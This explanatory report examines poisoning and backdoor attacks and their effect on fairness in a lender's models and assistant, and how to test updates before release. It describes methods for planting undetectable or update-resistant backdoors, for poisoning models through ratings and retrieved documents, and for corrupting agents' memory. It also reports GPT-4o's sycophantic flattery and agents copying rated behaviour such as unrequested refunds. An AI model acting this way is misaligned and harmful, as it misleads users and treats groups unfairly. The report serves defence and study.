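How much damage such attacks do also depends on the data. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best known attacks against undefended linear models, again with 3% poisoned data. Error rose by more than 30 points on the Enron emails, the spam data Koh and colleagues used, but by less than 4 points on some pairs of handwritten digits. The attacks were also ineffective on Adult, a set of census records. They show that linear models resist poisoning when the two classes are far apart, each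 class varies little, and the attacker has few kinds of record to choose from. The lender could estimate the first two from its own data. But a low overall risk would not show that group B is safe, because group B makes up only a tenth of the applicants.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary patterns

A backdoor can be hard to find because its trigger may look like a legitimate pattern. Suppose 40 borrowers named the same small employer and all repaid their loans. The employer may hire reliable people, or an attacker may have invented the 40 records so that anyone who names this employer will get a loan. The records could be identical in both cases.

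In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added hats to some training photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Nothing in such data distinguishes the trigger from a natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every method of detecting backdoors must make assumptions about the data or the attack. Their own method assumes that the trigger affects the model's predictions more strongly than any other feature.

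### Backdoors protected by cryptography

If the attacker trains the model, even full access to it may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan model from a dishonest provider. For a fee, the provider then tells applicants how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves them.

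One version of the attack works with any model. The provider adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the minor details of an application contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the provider wants. Someone who can only run the model and can't forge signatures can't find an input on which it differs from the version without the check. A fairness test on ordinary applicants would therefore give the same result for both versions.

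In a second version, the bank can inspect every parameter and all the training data. The provider follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, each with a single layer of random features. A bank that specifies the training procedure could defend itself by supplying the random numbers and requiring the provider to prove it used them, but this is harder if the bank also relies on the provider's expertise.

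*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a class of deep networks. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power would have only a slight chance of telling a backdoored network from one without a backdoor. The result requires that the network's first layer be random and fixed, and that its later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that receive almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently manipulate the model better than the key's owner can.

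These results matter less to a lender that trains its own model and fears only forged records. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get this kind of protection. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

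Kaneko tested this on four language models, giving attacker and defender equal numbers of examples. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models learned a simple secret rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93%. When the rule was very hard to learn, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a lender may have none until someone exploits it. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

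A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by working out the score for a case x from the suspect model's answers on other inputs. If the correct score is a linear function f, then f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) + f(0) for any u. The defender can therefore choose u at random, query the model at points that look like ordinary inputs, and combine the answers. Repeating this many times makes the result reliable, because a model that is accurate on average can't be wrong at most ordinary inputs. The method requires the true relationship to be close to a linear function or another simple form, which a lender would have to establish from data it trusts. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also finds that defence is possible in principle, but that it can require an impractical amount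 of computation, although it is easier for some simple models such as small decision trees.

### When nobody records group membership

Without group data, the lender can't measure its fairness gap. Konstantinov and Lampert warn that bias could then go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the system doesn't receive sensitive attributes for privacy reasons. In the worst case, the biased rule can also be as accurate as any other, so the gap may be the only sign of a problem. Missing group data also rules out some remedies, because FLEA needs group membership in the training data and the randomized rules need it for each decision.

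A group field does not solve the problem if attackers can fill it in. In the four-profile example, half of the forged records falsely list the applicant as a member of group B. The lender needs group data that attackers can't influence, for instance from a separate survey of a random sample of applicants.

Such a survey has to be fairly large. Among 1,000 applicants, about 100 would belong to group B, so the margin of error for the approval gap would be about 10 points at 95% confidence. The lender would need about 4,200 responses to reduce it to 5 points, the largest gap that forging 1% of the records can hide.

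## Assessing language models and agents that learn from users and memory

Suppose the lender adds a language-model assistant that answers applicants' questions and summarises their files for loan officers. The assistant can learn from users' ratings of its answers, further training text, documents it looks up, and notes it saves in memory. Ratings and training text change the model itself, whereas documents and notes change only its input.

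The assistant doesn't approve or refuse anyone, so the lender has to define a fairness gap in terms of the assistant's answers. The lender could send it pairs of questions that differ only in the applicant's group and compare how often it encourages each group to apply.

Researchers have measured differences between groups for retrieved documents and for one kind of backdoor. The evidence below on ratings, the number of poisoned documents and memory concerns other properties, such as truthfulness, flattery and the refusal of harmful requests. It shows that these channels can change a system's behavior, but not how much they would change a fairness gap.

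### Ratings and other user feedback

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an uncertain example of data poisoning. It posted many of its worst tweets because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft never made clear whether it had built in this ability or Tay had picked it up. Tay also wrote offensive replies that it hadn't been told to repeat, so it may have learned some of what it posted.

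Later products collect feedback in a more orderly way. OpenAI said in spring 2025 that it trains the models in ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, list GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Amazon CodeWhisperer among the programming assistants that record user reactions, such as accepting, dismissing or correcting a suggestion. Companies can change these practices, so a lender that builds on such a product should check its current terms.

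The best-documented failure of this kind involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

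OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

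Users' ratings are a useful signal, but giving them too much weight can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores the honest answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.66 to 0.58. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.62.

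OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests that governed release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and this persuaded the company to release it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so it was poorly suited to showing that the ratings were misleading.

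OpenAI's account is a preliminary assessment by the company responsible, and it does not compare groups of users. But ratings could create a fairness gap in the same way. Suppose one style of answer pleases 60% of the lender's group A users and 20% of its group B users, while another pleases 50% of both. If nine in ten ratings come from group A, the first style gets 56% approval overall and the second gets 50%. Training on these ratings would favour the first style, which serves group B worse.

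### What one user's votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested whether one ordinary user could deliberately damage a model through ratings. The user can't write the model's answers, but can ask questions in a way that makes the model give a chosen false answer about half the time, then vote for the false answers and against the true ones. If the operator trains the next version on everyone's votes, the false answer becomes more likely for all users.

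In the main experiment, 200 of 2,000 ratings came from the attacker and supported claims about an animal that doesn't exist. When forced to choose between a false description of the animal and a statement that it wasn't real, the original model chose the false description 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had phrased the questions. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

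False financial news spread even more easily. The model's rate of choosing it rose from 34% to 81%, and still reached 73% with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. The model returned to its original answers about the animal and the news even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Programming was the exception. There, 200 malicious ratings made the model use an insecure setting in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to replace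 something it knows. If so, existing stereotypes about a group might also be easy to strengthen, but the study did not test this.

The experiments tested only two fairly small open models, with 7 billion parameters each, and used simulated ratings. The operator of a live service might filter ratings or cap the number from each account. The main results come from one training method, KTO. With another, DPO, the reported rates were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers, although the paper calls the effects comparable.

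### How many poisoned documents it takes

Operators also update models by training them on new text. The GPT-4o update, for example, included fresher data. Organisations that can't afford to train a model from scratch often download one and continue training it on their own data, so they inherit any poisoning already in the model.

Research on data poisoning had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other groups, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

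As few as 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of every size tested. Davies and Gal (2025) note in a summary that the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016%. With 260 billion tokens of training text, that would be about 416,000 tokens, or some 1,700 per document. Smaller experiments found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

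The backdoor was harmless. It made the model produce gibberish when a set phrase appeared in the input, as Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering* describes. The study did not measure fairness, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor. Because the number is constant, a low poisoning rate is weak reassurance about backdoors. If an operator trains on 10 million documents and knows that at most 0.01% are poisoned, there could still be 1,000 poisoned documents, four times as many as the study needed. The finding doesn't show that 250 documents could widen a fairness gap on ordinary inputs, because ordinary text mentions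 most groups often and could outweigh 250 documents biased against one of them.

### A fairness backdoor that survives updates

Further training on clean data often weakens a backdoor, because the model forgets the trigger along with other things it learned earlier. In *Anchoring Bias*, Luo and Shu (2026) designed a backdoor that harms one group and resists this forgetting. They tested it on models that answer questions about images, including photographs of skin lesions.

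In one scenario, an attacker publishes a model, and a hospital downloads it and updates it on its own patients' images. The trigger is a pattern spread over the image and a phrase added to the question. When both are present, the model tends to diagnose melanoma in women whatever the lesion is, but is meant to keep judging men's images correctly. The attacker could therefore add the trigger to every patient's image and question and still harm mainly women.

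Luo and Shu made the backdoor last in two ways. They trained the model so that the trigger hardly changes how the model represents men's images but moves its representations of women's images into a tight cluster, which later training tends to shift as a unit. They also simulated the hospital's updates on substitute data and adjusted the trigger after each one, so that it came to depend on features that updates do not change.

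The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, on skin images with the trigger. The ranges cover three ways of updating the model. TrojFair and BadFair are earlier fairness backdoors that Luo and Shu adapted for comparison.

| Attack | Before any update | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu | 49 | 28–33 | 28–33 |
| TrojFair | 64 | 14–21 | 9–10 |
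| BadFair | 56 | 8–13 | 6–7 |

After two updates, the model with the new backdoor was about 92–94% accurate for men and 61–65% accurate for women when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its overall accuracy was about 95%, and the gap between men and women was at most 1.5 points, so it would have passed a fairness test on ordinary images. The hospital might have noticed something earlier, because the gap on ordinary images was 8.4 points before the first update. On chest X-rays, where the backdoor targeted men, it left a gap of 14–15 points after two updates.

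Rehearsing old examples can protect a model from forgetting, but it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Rehearsal left a gap of 71 points, compared with 58–69 for the other update methods. Luo and Shu explain that rehearsal preserves what the model learned first, including the backdoor. The size of the effect is uncertain because the gaps in this comparison are about twice those in the table, although both concern skin images.

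It is also unclear whether the attacker has access to the hospital's data. Luo and Shu assume not, but they also describe poisoning 10% of the training data "at each stage". If that includes the hospital's own updates, the backdoor's survival is much less surprising. The attacker also needs a good idea of how the hospital will use the model. When Luo and Shu tried the trigger on skin images from a different patient population, the gap peaked at about 7 points for one model and 12 for another.

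### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, cites a case in which one of them, Microsoft 365 Copilot, revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

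Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, measured how biased documents affect fairness. They asked 16 language models questions that the given facts could not settle. One question mentions a man and a woman who were late for a meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is

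score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − reversed answers) / (all such questions),

where a reversed answer picks the other person. A score of zero means that the model leans neither way.

Before answering, each model received ten short documents from one of three collections. The first contained only stereotypes, such as "women can't drive". The second contained reversed versions, such as "men can't drive", and the third mixed the two. The table shows gender bias scores for four of the models.

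| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-72B, instruction-tuned | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the increase was clearly larger than chance would explain. Qwen-72B's score rose even though the model had almost no bias without the documents. Reversed documents lowered the score of most models, but raised o4-mini's. Documents had much less influence when the question supplied the facts needed to answer it. The risk at the lender would therefore be greatest for applicants whose files contain little information.

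Telling a model to disregard stereotypes was unreliable. One such method cut a smaller Qwen model's score from 10.0 to 0.7 when the model had no documents, but the score was still 23.0 when it had stereotyped ones. Having another model first rewrite the documents as a neutral summary worked better and cut GPT-3.5's score from 14.5 to 6.4.

The experiment tests harsher conditions than ordinary use, since few real collections consist entirely of stereotypes. It also measured answers to multiple-choice questions, not decisions about people.

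The order of the documents matters too. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the bias of an answer is close to a weighted sum of the biases of the documents:

bias of answer ≈ w1 × b1 + w2 × b2 + … + wk × bk,

where b1 is the bias of the document in first position and w1 is the influence of that position, which differs between models. Suppose the weights for three positions are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and one document with a bias of 1 appears among neutral ones. It shifts the answer by 0.30 in first position but only 0.05 in third. An attacker therefore wants a document to rank highly as well as to be slanted.

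*Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack based on this principle. The attack adds plausible but biased documents, manipulates the search so that the system retrieves them, and then adds documents based on the system's biased answers to the collection. Each round gives the system more biased material to retrieve, much as classifiers trained on an earlier model's labels inherit its mistakes. Even without an attacker, the lender could create the same loop by storing the assistant's summaries where the assistant could later retrieve them.

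### Memory and accumulated experience

Some assistants also write their own notes. ChatGPT can remember things about its users, and OpenAI says that in some cases this made the sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Agents carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, and in programs such as OpenClaw they can revise the files that hold their instructions, memory and reusable skills. Researchers call agents that improve themselves in this way self-evolving.

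*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless experience can make agents less safe. The agents completed ordinary tasks on websites and saved short notes on how they did them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests along with the most relevant notes. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with equally long additions to the agents' general instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

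| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control shows that the content of the notes, not the extra length, caused most of the harm. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the notes described how to get something done, and none gave a reason to stop, so they strengthened the agent's tendency to act. Retrieving more notes made this worse. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests.

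In an earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in one programming agent. The agent worked through software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it used. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Shao and colleagues also gave agents records of past cases and how users had rated them. Leading models often copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. A customer service agent might offer refunds nobody had requested, because refunds had pleased earlier customers. This happened in more than 60% of cases for several models, but the researchers had written the records by hand, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in practice.

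*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could revise their own files with otherwise identical agents that could not. The self-revising agents completed more tasks (47% against 36%) but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. One self-revising agent wrote itself a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

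Those totals exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the fixed agent would pass and the self-revising one would fail. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the self-revising agents failed 32% of the time and the fixed agents 24%. Even these rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures.

User feedback can reinforce bad memories. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted misleading notes among correct ones in agents' memory, asked three rounds of related questions, and saved each answer as a new note. Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 77% of the questions in both the first and third rounds. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, the figure rose from 77% to 83%. Unlike the agents that learned only from harmless tasks, these agents had misleading notes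 in memory from the start.

None of these studies of memory compared demographic groups, but the refund example suggests how a fairness gap could arise. Suppose loan officers praise the lender's assistant for requesting extra documents from a few self-employed applicants in group B. The assistant saves this as a useful habit and starts asking everyone in group B for extra documents. If 100 typical applicants out of the group's 1,000 each month give up, the lender approves 57% of the remaining 900, or 513 people instead of 570. The approval gap would still be 3 points, although 57 fewer people in group B would get loans.

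## Deciding whether to release an update

An operator can stop a harmful update most easily before it affects anyone, by testing the new version while the old one stays in use. This release test requires a version that no longer changes, test data the update could not have influenced, and a passing standard set in advance.

### The release test, step by step

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out such a procedure for AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. Adapted to the lender, it has six steps:

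1. **Freeze the candidate.** The lender saves an exact copy of the new model, its thresholds and any stored memory. A later change to any of them creates a new candidate, which needs its own test.
2. **Fix the rule.** Before anyone sees results, the lender writes down what the update should improve, such as the default rate, and what it must not damage. Here, the update may widen the approval gap by at most 1 point compared with a chosen reference version.
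3. **Draw fresh test records.** These come from applicants whose identity and group the lender has verified, and nobody has used them to build the candidate.
4. **Run both versions on the same records,** and compare their decisions within each group.
5. **Release, hold or reject.** The lender releases the update if the data show that it stays within the limit, rejects it if they show that it doesn't, and otherwise holds it. The old version stays in use after a hold or a rejection.
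6. **Start small.** The lender first uses the released version for a small share of applicants, with limits set beforehand and a named person who can stop the trial. Going back to the old version restores the model, but it does not undo the refusals.

The third step protects the test from poisoning only if the test records arrive through a different channel from the training records. Otherwise forged applications can corrupt the test too, as the 50 did when they made a 6-point gap look like 3.8 points.

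Suppose the lender runs a candidate on one month's applicants. In group B, it refuses 12 people whom the reference approves and approves 8 whom the reference refuses. In group A, it changes 2% of decisions with no net effect. The gap widens by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.3. The interval includes the 1-point limit, so the lender holds the update. With three months of applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.1 to 0.9, and the lender could release it. If the candidate had refused 40 people in group B whom the reference approves, instead of 12, the one-month interval would run from 1.8 to 4.6, and the lender would reject the update.

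Using the same applicants for both versions makes the test much more precise, because only the decisions that differ between them add uncertainty. If the lender had tested the two versions on different months' applicants, the margin of error would have been about 4.6 points instead of 0.9. Lonkar warns that an operator may extend a test after an unclear result only if it planned for this beforehand. Each extra look at the results gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

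The method for calculating the interval also matters, because a method that gives more definite answers can be less reliable. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of updated models and compared two standard ways of building a 95% interval from the same data. The two intervals had the same width but different positions. The first led to 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, while the second led to 376 correct and 43 wrong. Thirteen of those 43 were that updating had reduced the gap, when it had not done so by the required margin.

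Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's rates alongside the gap, because treating one group worse can narrow the gap. The lender, for example, could close its 3-point gap by refusing another 270 people in group A. In their example with US employment records, updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap widened by 0.5 points.

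The lender's assistant is harder to test because someone has to grade its answers. If another model does the grading, its errors can let bad updates through. In Lonkar's simulation, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the grader could overrate new versions by 0.25. A test that relied on this grader's scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates. When the grader was checked against a separate set of trusted grades, the test accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 records in each sample, the corrected test accepted only 53–76% of the good updates, depending on the grader's bias. Lonkar did not test the procedure on a real agent.

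### Which version to compare with

Many small changes can add up to a large one if each update is compared only with the version before it. Suppose the lender's test allows each monthly update to widen the gap by 1 point. The 3-point gap can then reach 15 points in a year, although every update passed. If the lender compares each candidate with the original version instead, the gap can't exceed 4 points.

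That limit holds only while the applicants stay the same. After the local employer closed, the original version had a gap of 6 points, so a candidate with a gap of 7 would pass. The lender therefore also needs to check each candidate against its absolute tolerance of 5 points. It should decide in advance what to do when the version in use already exceeds that tolerance, because a candidate that cuts the gap from 6 points to 5.5 would fail this check but is an improvement.

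A fixed reference can also let the operator lose later gains. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) gives the invented example of a robot whose success rate at a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version is only 4 points worse than the first, so it passes a test that allows a 5-point drop from the first version. Likewise, the lender could close its gap completely and later let it grow back to 4 points.

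Ma and Wu's remedy is to replace the reference only when a test shows that the new version is at least as good. The reference can then improve but not decline, as long as the tests are right and the population doesn't change. Lonkar allows slightly worse replacements, but requires a separate "bridge test" that compares the new reference with the old one. For the lender, this gives

largest possible gap = original gap + allowance for each replacement + allowance for the latest update.

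If each replacement may add half a point, the gap can reach 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 5 points after two replacements, which is the most the lender will tolerate. This formula also assumes that the measure and the population stay the same.

### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when regulators approve a drug for being not much worse than the last approved drug, which was slightly worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only locked algorithms, but it was considering pre-approved change plans. It has since issued guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change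 Control Plan* (2025).

The simulated software sorted patients into ill and healthy. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 5 points, and at least one of them rose. Under this rule, a series of acceptable updates can still make the software worse. In one simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

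Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. The two strictest required an update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, and limited the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods. One of these two allowed more risk after the software had clearly improved. The table shows sensitivity in percent, averaged over 50 runs. The first two result columns give the sensitivity of the last approved version. The other two give the average over the whole run, which is lower when good updates arrive late.

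| Policy | Proposals slowly worsen (last version) | Proposals improve, then rise and fall (last version) | Training data grow (average) | Proposals improve greatly (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
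| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| The same, with more risk after improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Each simple comparison failed in one setting. Comparing with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by 7 points when proposals slowly worsened. Comparing with the first version worked there but failed when the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and recovered. By then the first version was so easy to match that this policy approved 43 versions in 100 periods. The two strictest policies avoided both failures and approved about three versions in the second setting.

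When proposals were mostly good, every policy that allowed updates ended with nearly the same sensitivity, but the strictest policies took longer to reach it. With growing training data, the strictest policies averaged 82.5% sensitivity, against 84.0% for comparing each proposal with the last version and 92.2% for approving everything. With large improvements, they averaged 1.4 to 1.8 points less than comparison with the last version. (The paper's text reports a 4% difference between final versions in that setting, but its table shows almost none.) Approving everything worked best when proposals were good, but an operator can't know in advance whether they will be.

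The simulations did not measure fairness, but Feng and colleagues note that an operator can set separate requirements for each subgroup. Equal opportunity compares sensitivity across groups, so a lender with suitable outcome data could require that sensitivity in group B not fall by more than a set amount.

Most of the simulations also assumed a stable population. In one where the ranking of the versions kept changing, a strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% when the model was never updated, because bad versions looked good at certain moments. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), proposed a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates, and that can also decline to make a prediction. It approved good updates quickly when the population was stable, and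 became cautious when performance often dropped. For the lender, declining to predict could mean sending the application to a loan officer. Feng's limit on the average loss holds only if the population changes by a bounded amount from one period to the next.

### Repeated tests and reused test data

Even with a good reference, some bad updates will pass by chance. If the lender tests twelve unacceptable updates independently, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one wrong approval is

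1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

The lender can prevent this by applying the 5% limit to all of the year's tests combined. If it divides the 5% equally among twelve tests, each may have an error rate of only 0.42%, and the lender needs about 2.6 times as many records to keep the interval as narrow as before. If it doesn't know how many updates there will be, it can give each test a smaller share than the last. Under Ma and Wu's rule, the first test gets an error rate of 3%, the second 0.8% and the twelfth 0.02%. The total never exceeds 5%, but the tests become harder and harder to pass. The strict policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon avoid this by limiting errors within a moving window, so old tests eventually stop counting towards the limit.

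These calculations assume fresh test data each time. If the lender reuses one test set, its developers can learn what passes, even without meaning to, and later versions come to fit that set better than they fit new applicants. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who submitted 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible. Each change gave weight to an irrelevant feature. The developer learned only whether each one had passed, and pushed further in any direction that had. With 100 test records and a 10% error rate per test, the chance of approving at least one worse model was 75%. The tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 0.5 for chance to 1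 for a perfect ranking.)

Yes-or-no answers therefore leak some information, though less than detailed scores do. Each answer can influence the developer's next proposal, so the possible sequences of twelve updates include 4,095 tests in all. Dividing a 5% budget equally among these tests would leave 0.0012% for each, and hardly any update would pass.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. When an update passes, they give its share of the budget to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions, since similar models tend to pass or fail together. In a second simulation, with 800 test records and 15 possible updates that were mostly beneficial, dividing the budget equally led to two approved updates on average. Their best method led to 5.5 and raised the final AUC from 0.75 to 0.80. This method requires the developer to describe in advance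 how they expect to update the model.

Choosing between many candidates causes a similar problem within a single update, because the highest score is often partly due to luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured this in four collections of real datasets and one of synthetic tasks. When the same data was used both to select and to evaluate an update, 12.5–25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data. Among accepted updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, 38–64% were not improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that appeared to gain more than 2 points.

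Sunaryono's stricter test splits the data into three parts, selects a candidate update on two and judges it on the third, then repeats this with the parts swapped. It accepts an update only if the cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. This cut the share of false improvements to between 0 and 1.7%, but kept only 34–80% of the worthwhile updates the simpler rule had accepted. Reserving one part of the data for judging gave similarly low error rates but accepted fewer updates. The study measured overall performance, and a gain for group B would be harder to confirm because the group supplies so few records.

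The lender's safest option is to test each update on new verified applicants and tell developers only whether it passed. If the lender has to reuse records, it should count every test, including failed ones, against the same budget. Restricting access to the results also helps against attackers, who could otherwise adjust poisoned records until the resulting model passed.

### When the test is too strict

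A test that rejects every update has a perfect record if operators count only bad approvals, but it stops the system from learning. Ma and Wu argue that operators should also count missed opportunities, meaning rounds in which at least one candidate was acceptable but the operator adopted none of the acceptable ones.

One study used a simulated robot that learned to push objects in a series of tasks. Each update had to improve the current task by at least 5 points without making any earlier task more than 5 points worse. One common statistical test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, considers the range of possible results but not how much they vary. With three comparisons, it needed 4,229 pairs of trials for each, or 25,374 trials in total, even if the robot's behaviour on old tasks hadn't changed. The largest budget was 20,000 trials. A test that counted how often the two versions gave different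 results needed only 117 pairs to confirm that an old skill was unchanged.

The next table shows what happened with a budget of 2,000 trials per update, over 32 runs of eight updates each.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| Range-based test | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| Test based on disagreements | 37% | 60% | 60% |
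| No test, training on the new task only | 100% | 99% | 28% |
| No test, training on old and new tasks | 100% | 0% | 100% |

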